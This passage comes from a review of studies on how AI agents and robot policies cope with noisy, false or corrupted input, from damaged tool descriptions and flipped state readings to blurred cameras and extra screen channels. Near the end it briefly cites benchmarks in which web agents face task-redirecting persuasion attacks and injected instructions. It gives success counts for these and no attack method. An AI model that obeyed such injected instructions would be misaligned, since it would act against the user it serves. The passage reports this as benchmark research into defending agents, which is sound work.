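Each could have missing, irrelevant or incorrect information, which gives 12 combinations. The tools' output stayed clean, so this experiment complements AgentNoiseBench.

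Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, once clean and once under every combination. APEX-Agents has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon has long tasks that span several applications, and scores each as solved or not. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, relative losses of 21.8% and 26.4%.

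Models differed much more than these averages suggest. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7% and Claude Opus 5 lost 15.8%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4.4%, while the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6% despite having the higher clean score. More capable models tended to lose less on both benchmarks, but with only ten models the trend was not significant.

On Toolathlon, missing information in the user's request did far more harm than any other combination. On APEX-Agents the harm was spread more evenly, though incorrect procedures did slightly more than the rest. A wrong procedure may matter more in legal or financial work, where the agent has to follow a method, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

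Xu and colleagues conclude that where an error occurs matters more than what kind it is. To test this, they checked whether different combinations of place and kind hurt the same tasks. The average correlation was 0.45 between combinations that altered the same text, 0.37 between those that shared only the kind of error, and 0.39 between those that shared neither. The gap of 0.08 between the first two has a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.15. Place does seem to matter a little more, but most of the correlation exists even between unrelated errors, presumably because some tasks are easily disrupted by any error.

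A closer look at tool contracts suggests that errors do more damage when they are hard to notice. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, false tool descriptions lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3. A missing tool is easy to discover, but a tool with a false description still runs without returning an error. In one example, a file reader was falsely described as accepting only certain file types. Each group had only 19 cases, though, so the two drops amount to four lost runs and one lost run.

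### Failures that the agent does not notice

Xu and colleagues read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the clean version. In 27, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In two it briefly expressed doubt, and in one it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user or checking the source. The agent never suspected that someone had altered its input. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps.

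In one case, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add. The buyer's valuation was 17.1 times earnings, the purchase price was 4.5 times earnings, and the target earned $466 million, so the answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = $5,871.6 million. The researchers removed the 17.1 from the notes carried over from an earlier conversation. A little more checking would have recovered it, because it still appeared twice in the presentation on which the task was based, but the agent searched the presentation only for the earnings figure. It then multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is the purchase price.

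The audit includes only failures. It leaves out runs where an agent noticed the damage, checked and succeeded, so it doesn't show how often agents notice damage overall. It also covers only one model, Flash, which lost the most on APEX-Agents. Flash lost 41 points there over 300 altered runs, but only ten of the 30 audited runs come from that benchmark. Most of the loss must therefore come from runs outside the audit, perhaps ones whose answers earned partial credit.

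Even when Hunyuan-3-High succeeded, it used 73% more tokens on average on altered tasks, and it completed 44% fewer tasks per million tokens. Median token use hardly changed, so a few very long runs account for the increase. For example, if nine runs use 100 tokens each and a tenth gets stuck in a loop and uses 830, the average rises by 73% and the median stays the same. An operator could limit this by capping tokens per run, but would lose the few successes that need a long recovery.

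### Training with damaged text

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained agents on damaged user messages and tool results. They used the same kind of reinforcement learning as the remedy in AgentHijack, but scored each attempt only against others with the same type of input, clean or noisy, so an attempt doesn't lose points merely because its conditions were harder.

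The agent made 64 attempts per task, with noise added to at most half. Training began without noise, and noise became more frequent and severe only when the agent's success rate on noisy attempts came within five points of its rate on clean ones. The table shows average success across six customer-service settings, first in their original form and then with AgentNoiseBench's noise in user messages and tool results.

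| Model and training | Clean | Noisy | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 19.3% | 14.9% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 28.6% | 22.1% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, training with noise | 29.9% | 25.9% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 28.7% | 21.5% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B, ordinary training | 35.9% | 27.5% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B, training with noise | 37.7% | 32.1% | 15% |

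Ordinary training made both models better at the tasks but left their relative degradation almost unchanged. Training with noise reduced that degradation by about two fifths, and the agents also gained one to two points on clean tasks in all six settings.

The method depended on mixing clean and noisy attempts. When Chen and colleagues added noise to every attempt, the 8B model succeeded on 13.25% of noisy food-delivery tasks, compared with 21.5% for the full method and 11.75% before training. On clean delivery tasks, it succeeded on 14.75%, compared with 22.25% for the full method. The model may have learned so little with noise from the start because an agent that fails nearly every attempt gets little information about what to do differently.

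The improvement comes with longer answers. On clean retail tasks, the 8B model's output rose to 3,923 tokens, from 1,982 with ordinary training. Its reasoning, which the paper lists separately, grew only slightly, so the total was about 24% higher if the two counts don't overlap. On noisy tasks, the agent wrote more but made fewer tool calls, 11.4 per task instead of 13.7.

The test may overstate how well the method works, because training and the test use nearly the same categories of noise: tools that fail, return incomplete or misleading data, or add padding. The results do not show whether an agent trained this way would cope with a misread account number or a log with no sign that lines are missing. Both models are also far weaker than current commercial agents, so those agents could gain less.

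## False state readings and noisy cameras in robots

Damaged input lowered agents' success in almost all the experiments described so far, but it improved performance in *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026). A language model using a robot arm solved a mechanical puzzle slightly faster with camera images, which it often misread, than with an exact description of the puzzle. In a simulated version, false readings nearly tripled another model's success rate.

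### The Lockbox

The Lockbox puzzle is a wooden panel with four moving parts, or joints. Two slide and two turn, and each has two positions. Whether a joint can move depends on the positions of the others, and the model has to work out these dependencies by trial and error. At each step the model picks a joint, the arm tries to move it, and the model receives a new observation. The goal is to move one particular joint within 20 steps.

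OpenAI's o1 made ten attempts with each of three inputs: a colour image, a colour image with depth added, and text giving the exact position of every joint. With the images, it had to compare two pictures to tell whether its last action had worked. A misreading is a step where the model wrongly described what its action had changed.

| Input | Success | Misread steps, average per run | Misreadings in total |
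|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 80% | 21.7% | 22, in all ten runs |
| Colour image with depth | 80% | 26.8% | 35, in all ten runs |
| Exact state as text | 80% | 4.9% | 6, in four runs |

The misreadings of the exact state can't come from poor vision. The model reported changes that contradicted the text in front of it.

The three inputs affected only how quickly runs succeeded. Eight of the ten runs had succeeded by step 11 with the colour image and by step 15 with the exact state. A simple program that imitates how people explore such puzzles solved every run from the exact state, 80% of them by step 9.

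The gap between 11 and 15 steps depends on when the eighth run succeeded, so one lucky run could have produced much of it. Dividing the total misreadings by the rates suggests that the average run lasted about ten steps with the colour image, 13 with depth and 12 with the exact state. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 44% to 97%.

An image may help because it shows how the parts block each other, which the text leaves out. Zenkri and Brock consider this but prefer the explanation that the misreadings themselves were useful. The results with depth images fit that explanation badly, because the model misread them more often than the plain colour images yet needed more steps with them.

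### Flipping the reported outcome

To test their explanation, Zenkri and Brock removed the camera and the arm. GPT-4o, an older and cheaper model than o1, worked on a simulated Lockbox whose state was given in text. The lock behaved normally, but after each action the software reported the opposite of the true outcome with a fixed probability. They varied this probability from 0% to 60% in steps of ten points, with 30 runs at each level.

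GPT-4o succeeded in seven of 30 runs (23.3%) when the readings were correct. Its success rate rose with the probability that a reading was flipped, and peaked when that probability was 40%, at about 2.85 times the starting rate, which corresponds to 20 of 30 runs. It fell at higher flip probabilities.

The rise is probably real despite the small samples. The 95% confidence intervals are 12% to 41% for seven successes and 49% to 81% for 20. Choosing the best of six noise levels exaggerates the difference, but even after correcting for this, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. The position of the peak is much less certain because each success rate has a standard error of about nine points. The best noise level could just as well be 30% or 50%.

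### Why better information cannot explain the gain

A reading in this experiment answers a yes-or-no question: did the joint move? A correct answer carries at most one bit of information. If the software flips the answer with probability p, the most it can carry is

> information per reading = 1 − H(p)
>
> H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

H(p) is the entropy of the flip, which measures how uncertain the agent is about whether a given reading is true.

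| Flip probability | Most a reading can carry |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 bit |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 20% | 0.28 bits |
| 30% | 0.12 bits |
| 40% | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |

At the level where GPT-4o did best, an agent would need at least 34 readings to learn as much as from one correct reading, more than it can get in 20 steps. The agent loses less information if the next description of the lock shows the joint's true position again, because it then learns the outcome one step late.

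Even so, noisy readings can't contain more information about the lock than correct ones. An agent with correct readings could flip 40% of them at random and have the same kind of readings as the noisy agent. An ideal agent therefore does at least as well with correct readings. If noise helped GPT-4o, it did so by changing how GPT-4o behaved.

The 50% level supports this. Zenkri and Brock fitted a parabola to their results, and it peaks at about 40%. Because a parabola is symmetrical, the curve is as high at 50% as at 30%, and far above its value without noise. If the fit is roughly right, GPT-4o did nearly as well at 50%, where the readings contained no information, as it did at the peak.

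### Do false readings break loops?

Zenkri and Brock suggest that noise helps because it interrupts repetition. When a joint is blocked, nothing on the panel changes, so the model's next input is almost the same as the last one and it tends to repeat its choices.

Suppose the model tries joints 3, 4 and 2, finds all three blocked, and starts again with joint 3. With correct readings, it may repeat this cycle until it runs out of steps. If each reading has a 40% chance of being flipped, all three are correct in 0.6³ = 22% of rounds. In the other 78%, the model reads that at least one joint has moved, which changes its input and may lead it to try joint 1, which is free.

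The study defines a loop as a sequence of at least three actions that occurs at least twice in a run. About 80% of the runs without noise contained a loop. That share was about a quarter lower at 40% flips and rose again at higher noise levels. Success tended to be lower in conditions with more loops (correlation −0.69).

This evidence is weaker than it looks because successful runs end early and so have fewer steps in which to repeat actions. By a rough calculation, an agent that picks one of four joints at random will repeat some three-action sequence in about three quarters of 20-step runs but only about a fifth of ten-step runs. Anything that raised the success rate would therefore lower the number of loops. A fairer comparison would count repetitions only in the opening steps that every run completed.

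A success rate of 23.3% also means little without a random baseline. In a hypothetical lock where each joint can move only while the one before it is open and the one after it is closed, a perfect player opens the fourth joint in four steps. An agent that picks at random needs 40 steps on average, but it succeeds within 20 in 33% of runs. The real Lockbox may be harder or easier for a random agent, but GPT-4o may have done no better with correct readings than an agent that ignored them. If so, almost any disruption could have helped.

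Several controls would separate the effect of false readings from that of plain randomness:

- an agent that picks joints at random, to set the floor;
- correct readings, with the software replacing some of the model's choices with random ones;
- correct readings and a higher temperature, for more varied output;
- correct readings with random words added, which change the input without making it false;
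- correct readings, with software that refuses to repeat a sequence of actions that changed nothing.

If any of the last four raised success to around 67%, there would be no reason to think false readings have a special benefit. Refusing repeated sequences would also be a better remedy in practice, since it doesn't deceive the agent. Vardanyan's browser agent already has a similar rule against repeating a failed action.

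Zenkri and Brock describe loops as a possible mechanism and say that the simulation does not directly explain the physical results, which came from a different model. They also note that they tested only one puzzle layout and only OpenAI models, which are no longer state of the art. Newer models may get stuck less often and so benefit less from noise.

### Noisy sensing in a grid game

Newer models showed a similar pattern in a study from Megagon Labs, though the evidence is much more limited. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had five language models play a text game in which the agent collects three keys on a grid and leaves through a door. The agent sees only the 5×5 block of cells around it, and the software randomly replaces some of them with a wrong symbol or a question mark.

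In the main test, the noise level varied between 0% and 20%. If each cell is corrupted with a probability of 20%, a view of 25 cells contains five false ones on average and is fully correct in only 0.4% of steps (0.8²⁵). The game also had moves that failed at random, hidden cells, spreading hazards and sudden rule changes. The four stronger models won between 22% and 50% of their games, depending on the size of the grid. Because all the disturbances were active together, these scores don't show how much the noise alone affected performance.

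A separate experiment tested noise alone. Moderate noise raised the win rates of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, while Gemini 3 Flash did worse at higher noise levels. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that the models differ in when they check an observation before proceeding.

Each point on these curves is based on five games, so a single game changes the win rate by 20 percentage points. An agent that always had a 60% chance of winning would score 100% at 8% of the points and 40% or less at 32% of them, so a bump in the middle of the curve could easily be due to chance. Even a rise from two wins to five would not be statistically significant.

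Another result from the same series fits the idea that disruption alone can help. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the software moved it to a fixed landing cell every ten steps. These jumps interrupted the agent but gave it no false information. This result also comes from five games per point, and jumps at intermediate intervals hurt the same model.

### Blurred cameras

The Lockbox agent chose among four joints, so a random choice was often useful. A vision-language-action model, a robot policy that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, can go wrong in far more ways, and moving its gripper at random will almost never pick up a cup.

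*StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. It applied up to 19 kinds of image corruption that the policies had not been trained on, at the three highest of five severity levels. The table shows success on LIBERO's long tasks under Gaussian blur, with 500 attempts per figure.

| Policy | Clean | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
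|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 55.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.4% | 78.0% | 38.4% | 6.2% |
| π0.5 | 92.0% | 11.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 94.4% | 37.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| StableVLA | 93.6% | 55.4% | 31.2% | 2.8% |
| StableVLA, softmax variant | 93.2% | 60.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |

Five of the six policies score almost the same on clean images, but at severity 3 their scores range from 11% to 78%. A robot's operator would not have learned of this difference from a test on clean images. The drop at severity 5 is also far larger than any drop the blur filter caused in screenshot clicking.

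Fu and colleagues built the softmax variant to test one design choice in StableVLA. It did better than the finished version at two of the three blur levels, but no one would use it as a policy, because it solved only 72.2% of the clean tasks in another part of LIBERO, compared with 96.2% for the finished version.

Other corruptions did much less harm. At severity 5, π0.5 solved 93.2% of the long tasks with altered brightness, 94.0% with altered colour saturation and 88.2% with heavy JPEG compression. These changes leave the outlines of objects largely intact, while blur removes them. π0.5 averaged 47.7% over 18 corruptions at severity 5, but its results on individual corruptions ranged from complete failure to near-perfect.

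One of the averages also seems to include a misprinted score. On LIBERO's goal tasks, π0.5 scored 8.2% with mildly altered brightness but 97.2% and 97.0% at the two stronger levels. The true figure is presumably 98.2%, which would raise the policy's severity-3 average on these tasks from 87.2% to 92.2%, much closer to StableVLA's 93.4%.

### Oil and plastic on a real lens

Fu and colleagues also tested three policies on a two-armed robot, using four tasks such as pouring water and packing a doll into a box. They added noise and blur to the images in software, and smeared oil on the lens or covered it with plastic. Each policy had ten attempts per task and condition. The table shows averages across the four tasks.

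| Condition | π0.5 | VLA-Adapter | StableVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.5% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Noise | 20.9% | 7.6% | 33.3% |
| Blur | 56.7% | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| Oil on the lens | 62.5% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Plastic cover | 52.5% | 20.0% | 47.5% |

The published table reports drops in percentage points, which favours policies with low clean scores. StableVLA has the smallest drop in every task, but π0.5 still succeeded more often with blur, oil and plastic, and StableVLA was ahead only with noise. Each figure for oil and plastic comes from 40 attempts, so the gaps between the two policies there could be due to chance.

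### Filtering or restoring the image

StableVLA adapts VLA-Adapter to handle noisy images by replacing the projector, the component that passes features from the image encoder to the language model. The new projector measures how strongly each feature varies together with the others across the image and suppresses the features that vary on their own. This assumes that random noise is unrelated to the objects in the scene. A parallel path passes the features on unfiltered, because the robot needs fine detail for precise movements.

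StableVLA needed no corrupted training images, and its gains over VLA-Adapter were largest under severe corruption. At severity 5, StableVLA averaged 45.3% on long tasks, compared with 26.2% for VLA-Adapter, and 82.0% on tasks that test spatial relations, compared with 58.5%. StableVLA has 0.5 billion parameters and π0.5 has three billion, but their averages under corruption are close. At severity 5, StableVLA leads on two groups of LIBERO tasks and π0.5 leads on the other two.

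Another approach is to repair the camera images and leave the policy unchanged. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) put a separate network between the camera and the policy. They trained it on pairs of clean and artificially damaged images to match the clean image pixel by pixel, preserve structure, and produce images that a second network could not tell from real ones.

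| Corruption | π0.5 on LIBERO, without → with restoration | SmolVLA on Meta-World, without → with restoration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% → 89% | 58.0% → 47.0% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% → 89% | 33.0% → 40.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 87% → 79% | 27.6% → 34.6% |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62% → 89% | 20.0% → 41.4% |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2% → 87% | 20.6% → 32.2% |
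| Water drops | 68% → 87% | 40.0% → 43.3% |

SmolVLA is a much smaller policy than π0.5, and Meta-World is another set of simulated robot tasks. Restoration brought π0.5 from 2% back up to 87% under heavy black lines. It hurt π0.5 under Gaussian noise, although Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues list that result among the recoveries. SmolVLA also did worse with restoration on clean images, apparently because it is more sensitive to small differences between restored and real images.

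Whether to leave restoration on all the time depends on how often images are damaged. If the five corruptions were equally common, SmolVLA would gain about ten points on damaged images and lose 11 on clean ones, so restoration would help overall only if more than half of images were damaged. For π0.5, the threshold would be about 3%. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest turning on the restoration network only when a detector finds a fault.

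The results may not carry over to new scenes, because the network learned from successful runs of the same tasks it was tested on, with the same kinds of damage. This matters most for the black square, because no network can recover what was behind it from a single image. The network has to fill the gap with what usually appears there, which works well in ten familiar scenes. But if someone has moved the cup, the network might paint it in the old place, replacing an obvious fault with a convincing false image.

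### Adapting while the robot works

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, use the fact that many robot policies plan further ahead than they act. Suppose a policy plans six movements at a time but carries out only three before it looks again. If the camera blurs after the third movement, the method, called SALT, works as follows:

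1. The policy still has movements 4 to 6 from its last plan, which it made from a clear image.
2. From the blurred image, it makes a new plan, which also begins with movement 4.
3. The software compares the image features with those from the previous look. A large change switches adaptation on for the rest of the task.
4. The software adjusts a small set of the policy's parameters so that its plan from the blurred image moves closer to the old movements 4 to 6.
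5. The adjusted policy plans again, the robot carries out three movements, and the remaining three become the target for the next adjustment.

The old plan is slightly out of date, but it is a better guide than a new plan made from the corrupted image. Lee and colleagues compared both with the plan the policy would have made from a clear image at the same moment. The median distance from that plan was 0.643 for the old plan and 1.294 for the new one.

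The tests of SALT used ten long LIBERO tasks, with 200 attempts per corruption. The corruption began 30% to 70% of the way through the task and lasted until the end. The Gaussian blur had a standard deviation of five pixels, which leaves about 15% of the contrast in a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels.

| Corruption | SmolVLA, without → with SALT | GR00T N1.7, without → with SALT |
|---|---|---|
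| None | 71.5% → 70.5% | 81.5% → 82.0% |
| Motion blur | 63.0% → 68.5% | 76.5% → 78.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 25.0% → 43.0% | 46.0% → 55.5% |
| Zoom blur | 29.0% → 42.0% | 53.0% → 63.5% |
| Glass blur | 56.5% → 58.5% | 40.0% → 54.0% |
| Fog | 46.0% → 54.0% | 78.0% → 78.5% |
| Average of the five | 43.9% → 53.2% | 58.7% → 66.0% |

SALT recovered about a third of the average loss for both policies. More precise targets would have added little. When Lee and colleagues used the plan SmolVLA would have made from a clear image, which is unavailable on a real robot, the average rose only to 56.9%.

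The method depends on learning from an old plan made from a clear image. When the policy learned from its own new plan instead, SmolVLA's average fell to 42.9%, slightly below its score without adaptation. Shifting the old plan by four movements removed the whole gain. A single adjustment at the start of the corruption raised the average to 45.5%, so most of the gain came from repeated adjustments. The method hardly changed success when the image was corrupted from the first moment, because the policy had no plan from a clear image to learn from.

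On a real robot arm with three table-top tasks, SALT raised the average share of the task completed from 0.46 to 0.61 under artificial blur and fog, and from 0.51 to 0.62 when someone switched off the lights or covered a camera with mesh. In the block-stacking task with the lights off, no method made meaningful progress. SALT could also fail if the scene changes at the same time as the image. For instance, if a person moves the target while switching off the light, the old plan would steer the robot towards the wrong place.

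### Finding the fault that matters

A robot with several camera faults may benefit from fixing one and not from fixing another. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, measure the benefit directly:

> benefit of removing a fault = failure rate with it − failure rate without it, all other faults unchanged

A version of π0.5, controlling a real arm, attempted to put a cube into a bowl 25 times in each condition. Removing near-darkness would have lowered the failure rate by 0.96, fog by 0.56, blur by 0.24 and a distracting extra object by 0.04, which is one failure in 25 attempts.

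Recognising a fault was much easier than judging how much harm it did. GPT-5.6 Sol, shown example images of successful and failed attempts, rated the extra object's responsibility at 0.35, almost nine times its measured effect. Sobolewski and colleagues trained a small model on recorded attempts by the specific policy, and its estimates on this robot were within 0.03 of the measured values. The small model can judge only the kinds of fault that appear in its training data.

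One fault can also hide the benefit of fixing another. In simulation, OpenVLA failed when poor lighting and a changed camera angle occurred together. The estimated reduction in failure risk was 0.04 from correcting the lighting alone, 0.19 from correcting the angle alone, and 0.86 from correcting both. The measured reduction from correcting both was 0.85. A technician who fixed only the lights would see almost no improvement and might wrongly conclude that the lighting was not a problem.

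## Whether extra observation channels make agents more robust

A robot with two faulty inputs may need both repaired. Developers of screen agents often accept that each channel has faults and provide two, usually a screenshot and an accessibility tree, hoping that the agent can use one to compensate for faults in the other.

A second channel could help in two ways. It could raise success on clean input, and it could shrink the loss when one channel is corrupted. An agent can get either benefit without the other. If S is the success rate on clean input and S′ the rate with the first channel corrupted, then

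> gain on clean input = S(both channels) − S(first alone)
>
> protection = [S(first alone) − S′(first alone)] − [S(both channels) − S′(both channels)]

Suppose shrinking the screenshot cuts a screenshot-only agent's success rate from 50% to 25%, and the rate of an agent that also has the tree from 50% to 40%. The tree adds nothing on clean input, but it prevents 15 points of loss when the screenshot is shrunk. Most published comparisons include only clean runs, so they can't measure this protection.

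### What a second channel adds in theory

The case for more channels has a proof behind it. The statistician I. J. Good showed in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that a reasoner who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at a free observation before deciding. If U(a) is the utility of action a, and o is the new observation, then

> maxₐ E[U(a)] ≤ E[ maxₐ E[U(a) | o] ]

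A reasoner that looks before choosing the best action does at least as well on average as one that chooses without looking, because it could always ignore the observation and take the same action. Its average result is better if some possible observation would change its decision.

The proof assumes that the observation uses no resources and that the reasoner knows how often each channel is wrong. Agents usually satisfy neither condition, and a simple example shows how much the second one matters. An agent has to determine whether a checkbox is ticked, and each of its channels is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others.

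With two channels, both are right in 81% of cases, both are wrong in 1%, and they disagree in 18%. If nothing indicates which one is right, the agent can only guess when they disagree, and it guesses wrong half the time. Its error rate is 1% + 9% = 10%, the same as with one channel. With three channels it can follow the majority, which is wrong only if at least two channels are:

> 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

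Two channels are still useful if the agent can verify the checkbox's state another way, such as by zooming in or opening the settings page. It then verifies only the 18% of readings on which the channels disagree. If this verification is always right, the only remaining errors are the 1% of readings where both channels are wrong.

These gains depend on the channels failing separately. The table compares independent errors with two cases in which a shared fault makes all the channels wrong at once. In the middle column, a shared fault causes half of each channel's errors.

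| Channels and rule | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two, guess when they disagree | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two, check when they disagree | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| Three, follow the majority | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |

Many pairs of channels share faults. HTML and the accessibility tree come from the same page code, so a button without a name usually lacks one in both. Set-of-marks software normally draws its boxes from the tree or the page's code, so an element missing there has no box either. OCR on a shrunken screenshot reads the same blurred letters as the model. A screenshot and a tree share fewer faults, because resizing damages only the image and careless labelling damages only the tree. But both will be out of date if the software captures them before the page has loaded.

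### Channels of unequal quality

When two channels disagree and an agent picks between them at random, its error rate is the average of theirs. If one channel errs 10% of the time and the other 30%, the agent errs 20% of the time, twice as often as it would with the better channel alone. An ideal reasoner would follow the better channel whenever the two disagreed and err 10% of the time.

The same rule shows why a test on clean input can miss the value of a second channel. Suppose the screenshot and the tree each err 10% of the time, and then a corruption raises the tree's error rate to 40%:

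| Agent | Errors, clean | Errors, tree corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Tree only | 10% | 40% |
| Screenshot only | 10% | 10% |
| Both, guess when they disagree | 10% | 25% |

All three agents appear to perform equally well on clean input. When the input is corrupted, giving the tree-only agent a screenshot halves its performance loss, but giving the screenshot-only agent the tree causes a loss it would otherwise have avoided. So whether a second channel makes an agent more robust depends on which channel the agent already had and which one fails.

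In practice, an extra channel also increases the number of tokens an agent must process. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), which describes a safety system that reads the whole desktop through the accessibility tree, reports that a single capture can reach 200,000 tokens. A screenshot takes at most 1,568 tokens on the standard tier of Anthropic's models. A short list of elements takes far fewer tokens than a full capture. In the D2Snap experiments, the text that came with a marked screenshot averaged about 1,460 tokens.

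Longer observations can hurt performance as well as raise cost, because a model may not be able to ignore what it doesn't need. In the NEC study of web agents, the stronger models did better with full HTML than with the much shorter tree, while the small open models did worse. The ability to ignore an observation, which the proof assumes, seems to vary between models.

The extra channel may also contain faults. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* corrects wrong positions in the tree before using them, and reports dialog placeholders that appear without the dialog itself. Robots have similar trouble. In the Lockbox experiment, OpenAI's o1 misread the puzzle more often when the researchers added depth to the colour image.

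### Adding a channel to clean input

The best-known comparison is in the original OSWorld paper (Xie et al., 2024), which tested agents on 369 desktop tasks with four kinds of input. One was the accessibility tree, which included the positions of on-screen elements, so an agent could read off where to click.

| Model | Tree | Screenshot | Both | Set-of-marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (tree alone: GPT-4) | 12.2% | 5.3% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
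| GPT-4o | 11.4% | 5.0% | 11.2% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini Pro Vision (tree alone: Gemini Pro) | 2.4% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Not tested | 2.4% | 4.4% | 6.7% |

Adding the tree to the screenshot more than doubled the scores of GPT-4V and GPT-4o, but adding the screenshot to the tree did not raise GPT-4o's overall score. On operating system tasks, its score rose from 20.8% with the tree alone to 41.7% with both, while on everyday programs such as the browser and email, it fell from 16.8% to 12.3%.

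Xie and colleagues conclude that the value of the accessibility tree varies by model, since Gemini Pro Vision did worse with it. That drop was about nine tasks in a single run and could be chance. The lower three rows are all below the 8.1% that an agent would score by declaring every task impossible, so they are weak evidence about channels. The results for the two OpenAI models are solid, but they come from a time when models could rarely click the right button from a screenshot. Much of the tree's value may have come from the coordinates it supplied, which matter less to a model that clicks accurately.

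Schiepanski and Piël found the same weakness in GPT-4o on 52 saved web pages. With a plain screenshot, it named the right elements on one page (1.9%). Set-of-marks raised that to 35 pages (67.3%), and the text list alone to 32 (61.5%). They infer that the image adds little to the text list.

The reported p-value of 0.37 is consistent with GPT-4o solving about seven pages only with the image and about four only without it. The 95% interval for the effect of removing the image runs from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 7, so the image could help a great deal or not at all. The test also scored single pages, so the agent never saw the result of a click, which may be when a screenshot helps most.

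Newer agents are harder to compare. Adding an accessibility tree can change how long an agent takes as well as whether it succeeds. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) counted the steps that Agent S2 needed on one task from each of nine applications.

| Application | Screenshot | Screenshot and tree | Screenshot, tree and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Email (Thunderbird) | 14 | 20 | 8 |
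| Code editor (VS Code) | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Word processor | 21 | 50 | 16 |
| Media player (VLC) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Image editor (GIMP) | 49 | 17 | 12 |
| Presentations | 32 | 50 | 50 |
| Browser (Chrome) | 11 | 8 | 17 |
| Spreadsheet | 14 | 50 | 10 |

With the accessibility tree, the agent took more steps on five tasks and fewer on three. It used all 50 allowed steps on each of the three office tasks, so it probably failed them or barely finished. The office programs have trees with thousands of entries, and the researchers cut the tree off at 10,000 tokens, so the extra channel was probably itself corrupted in those programs.

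With numbered boxes on the screenshot, the spreadsheet task took 10 steps instead of 50, and the word-processor task took 16 instead of 50. This may be because the numbers connect each entry in the list to a place in the picture, which the agent otherwise has to work out. But with only one run per task, a single lucky or unlucky click could explain any one result.

Building the tree took 3 to 26 seconds, depending on the application. At 26 seconds per step, building the trees for a 50-step task would take almost 22 minutes. Office programs took the longest, and the tree also seemed to help least in them.

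OSWorld's leaderboard can't show whether extra observation channels help agents. Among the 16 agents that Abhyankar and colleagues compared, the six that used only screenshots scored between 23.7% and 41.4%, and none of the ten that used accessibility trees or set-of-marks scored above 11.7%. But the screenshot agents ran on newer models and had 50 or 100 steps, while the others had 15.

Two safety studies compare observation channels while holding the model fixed. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on a calendar site. The agent completed the user's task in 13 of 104 runs with the tree alone (12.5%) and in 9 of 105 with a screenshot added (8.6%). The difference is not significant. The paper gives a p-value above 0.5, although Fisher's exact test on these counts gives about 0.4. The 95% confidence interval for the screenshot's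 effect runs from a loss of 12 percentage points to a gain of 4. Attacks succeeded about equally often, nine times with the tree alone and eleven times with the screenshot added.

Contreras, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) report in *ProjGuard* that adding a tree to screenshots raised task completion by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 but made no difference for GPT-5.2, apparently on tasks that contained injected instructions.

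The largest recent comparison uses VisualWebArena, a set of 910 web tasks that often depend on pictures. In *Probe to Act*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B with plain screenshots and with set-of-marks, where it also received a numbered text list of the page's elements. Overall success was 18.5% with plain screenshots and 24.6% with set-of-marks. Success rose from 15.8% to 27.8% on the classified-ads site and from 19.1% to 29.6% on the shopping site, but fell from 20.0% to 10.0% on the forum. Li and colleagues argue in general that marks clutter dense pages, which might explain the forum result.

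In these experiments, the input also determined how the agent acted. An agent given a plain screenshot had to return coordinates, while one given the list returned an element's number. Part of the gain from the list may therefore come from easier clicking rather than better information about the page.

### One channel damaged, the other intact

The difference between seeing an element and being able to click it matters when a channel fails. Li and colleagues randomly deleted 10% or 30% of the interactive elements from the text list, along with their numbered boxes on the screenshot. The elements themselves still worked and were as visible in the screenshot as before.

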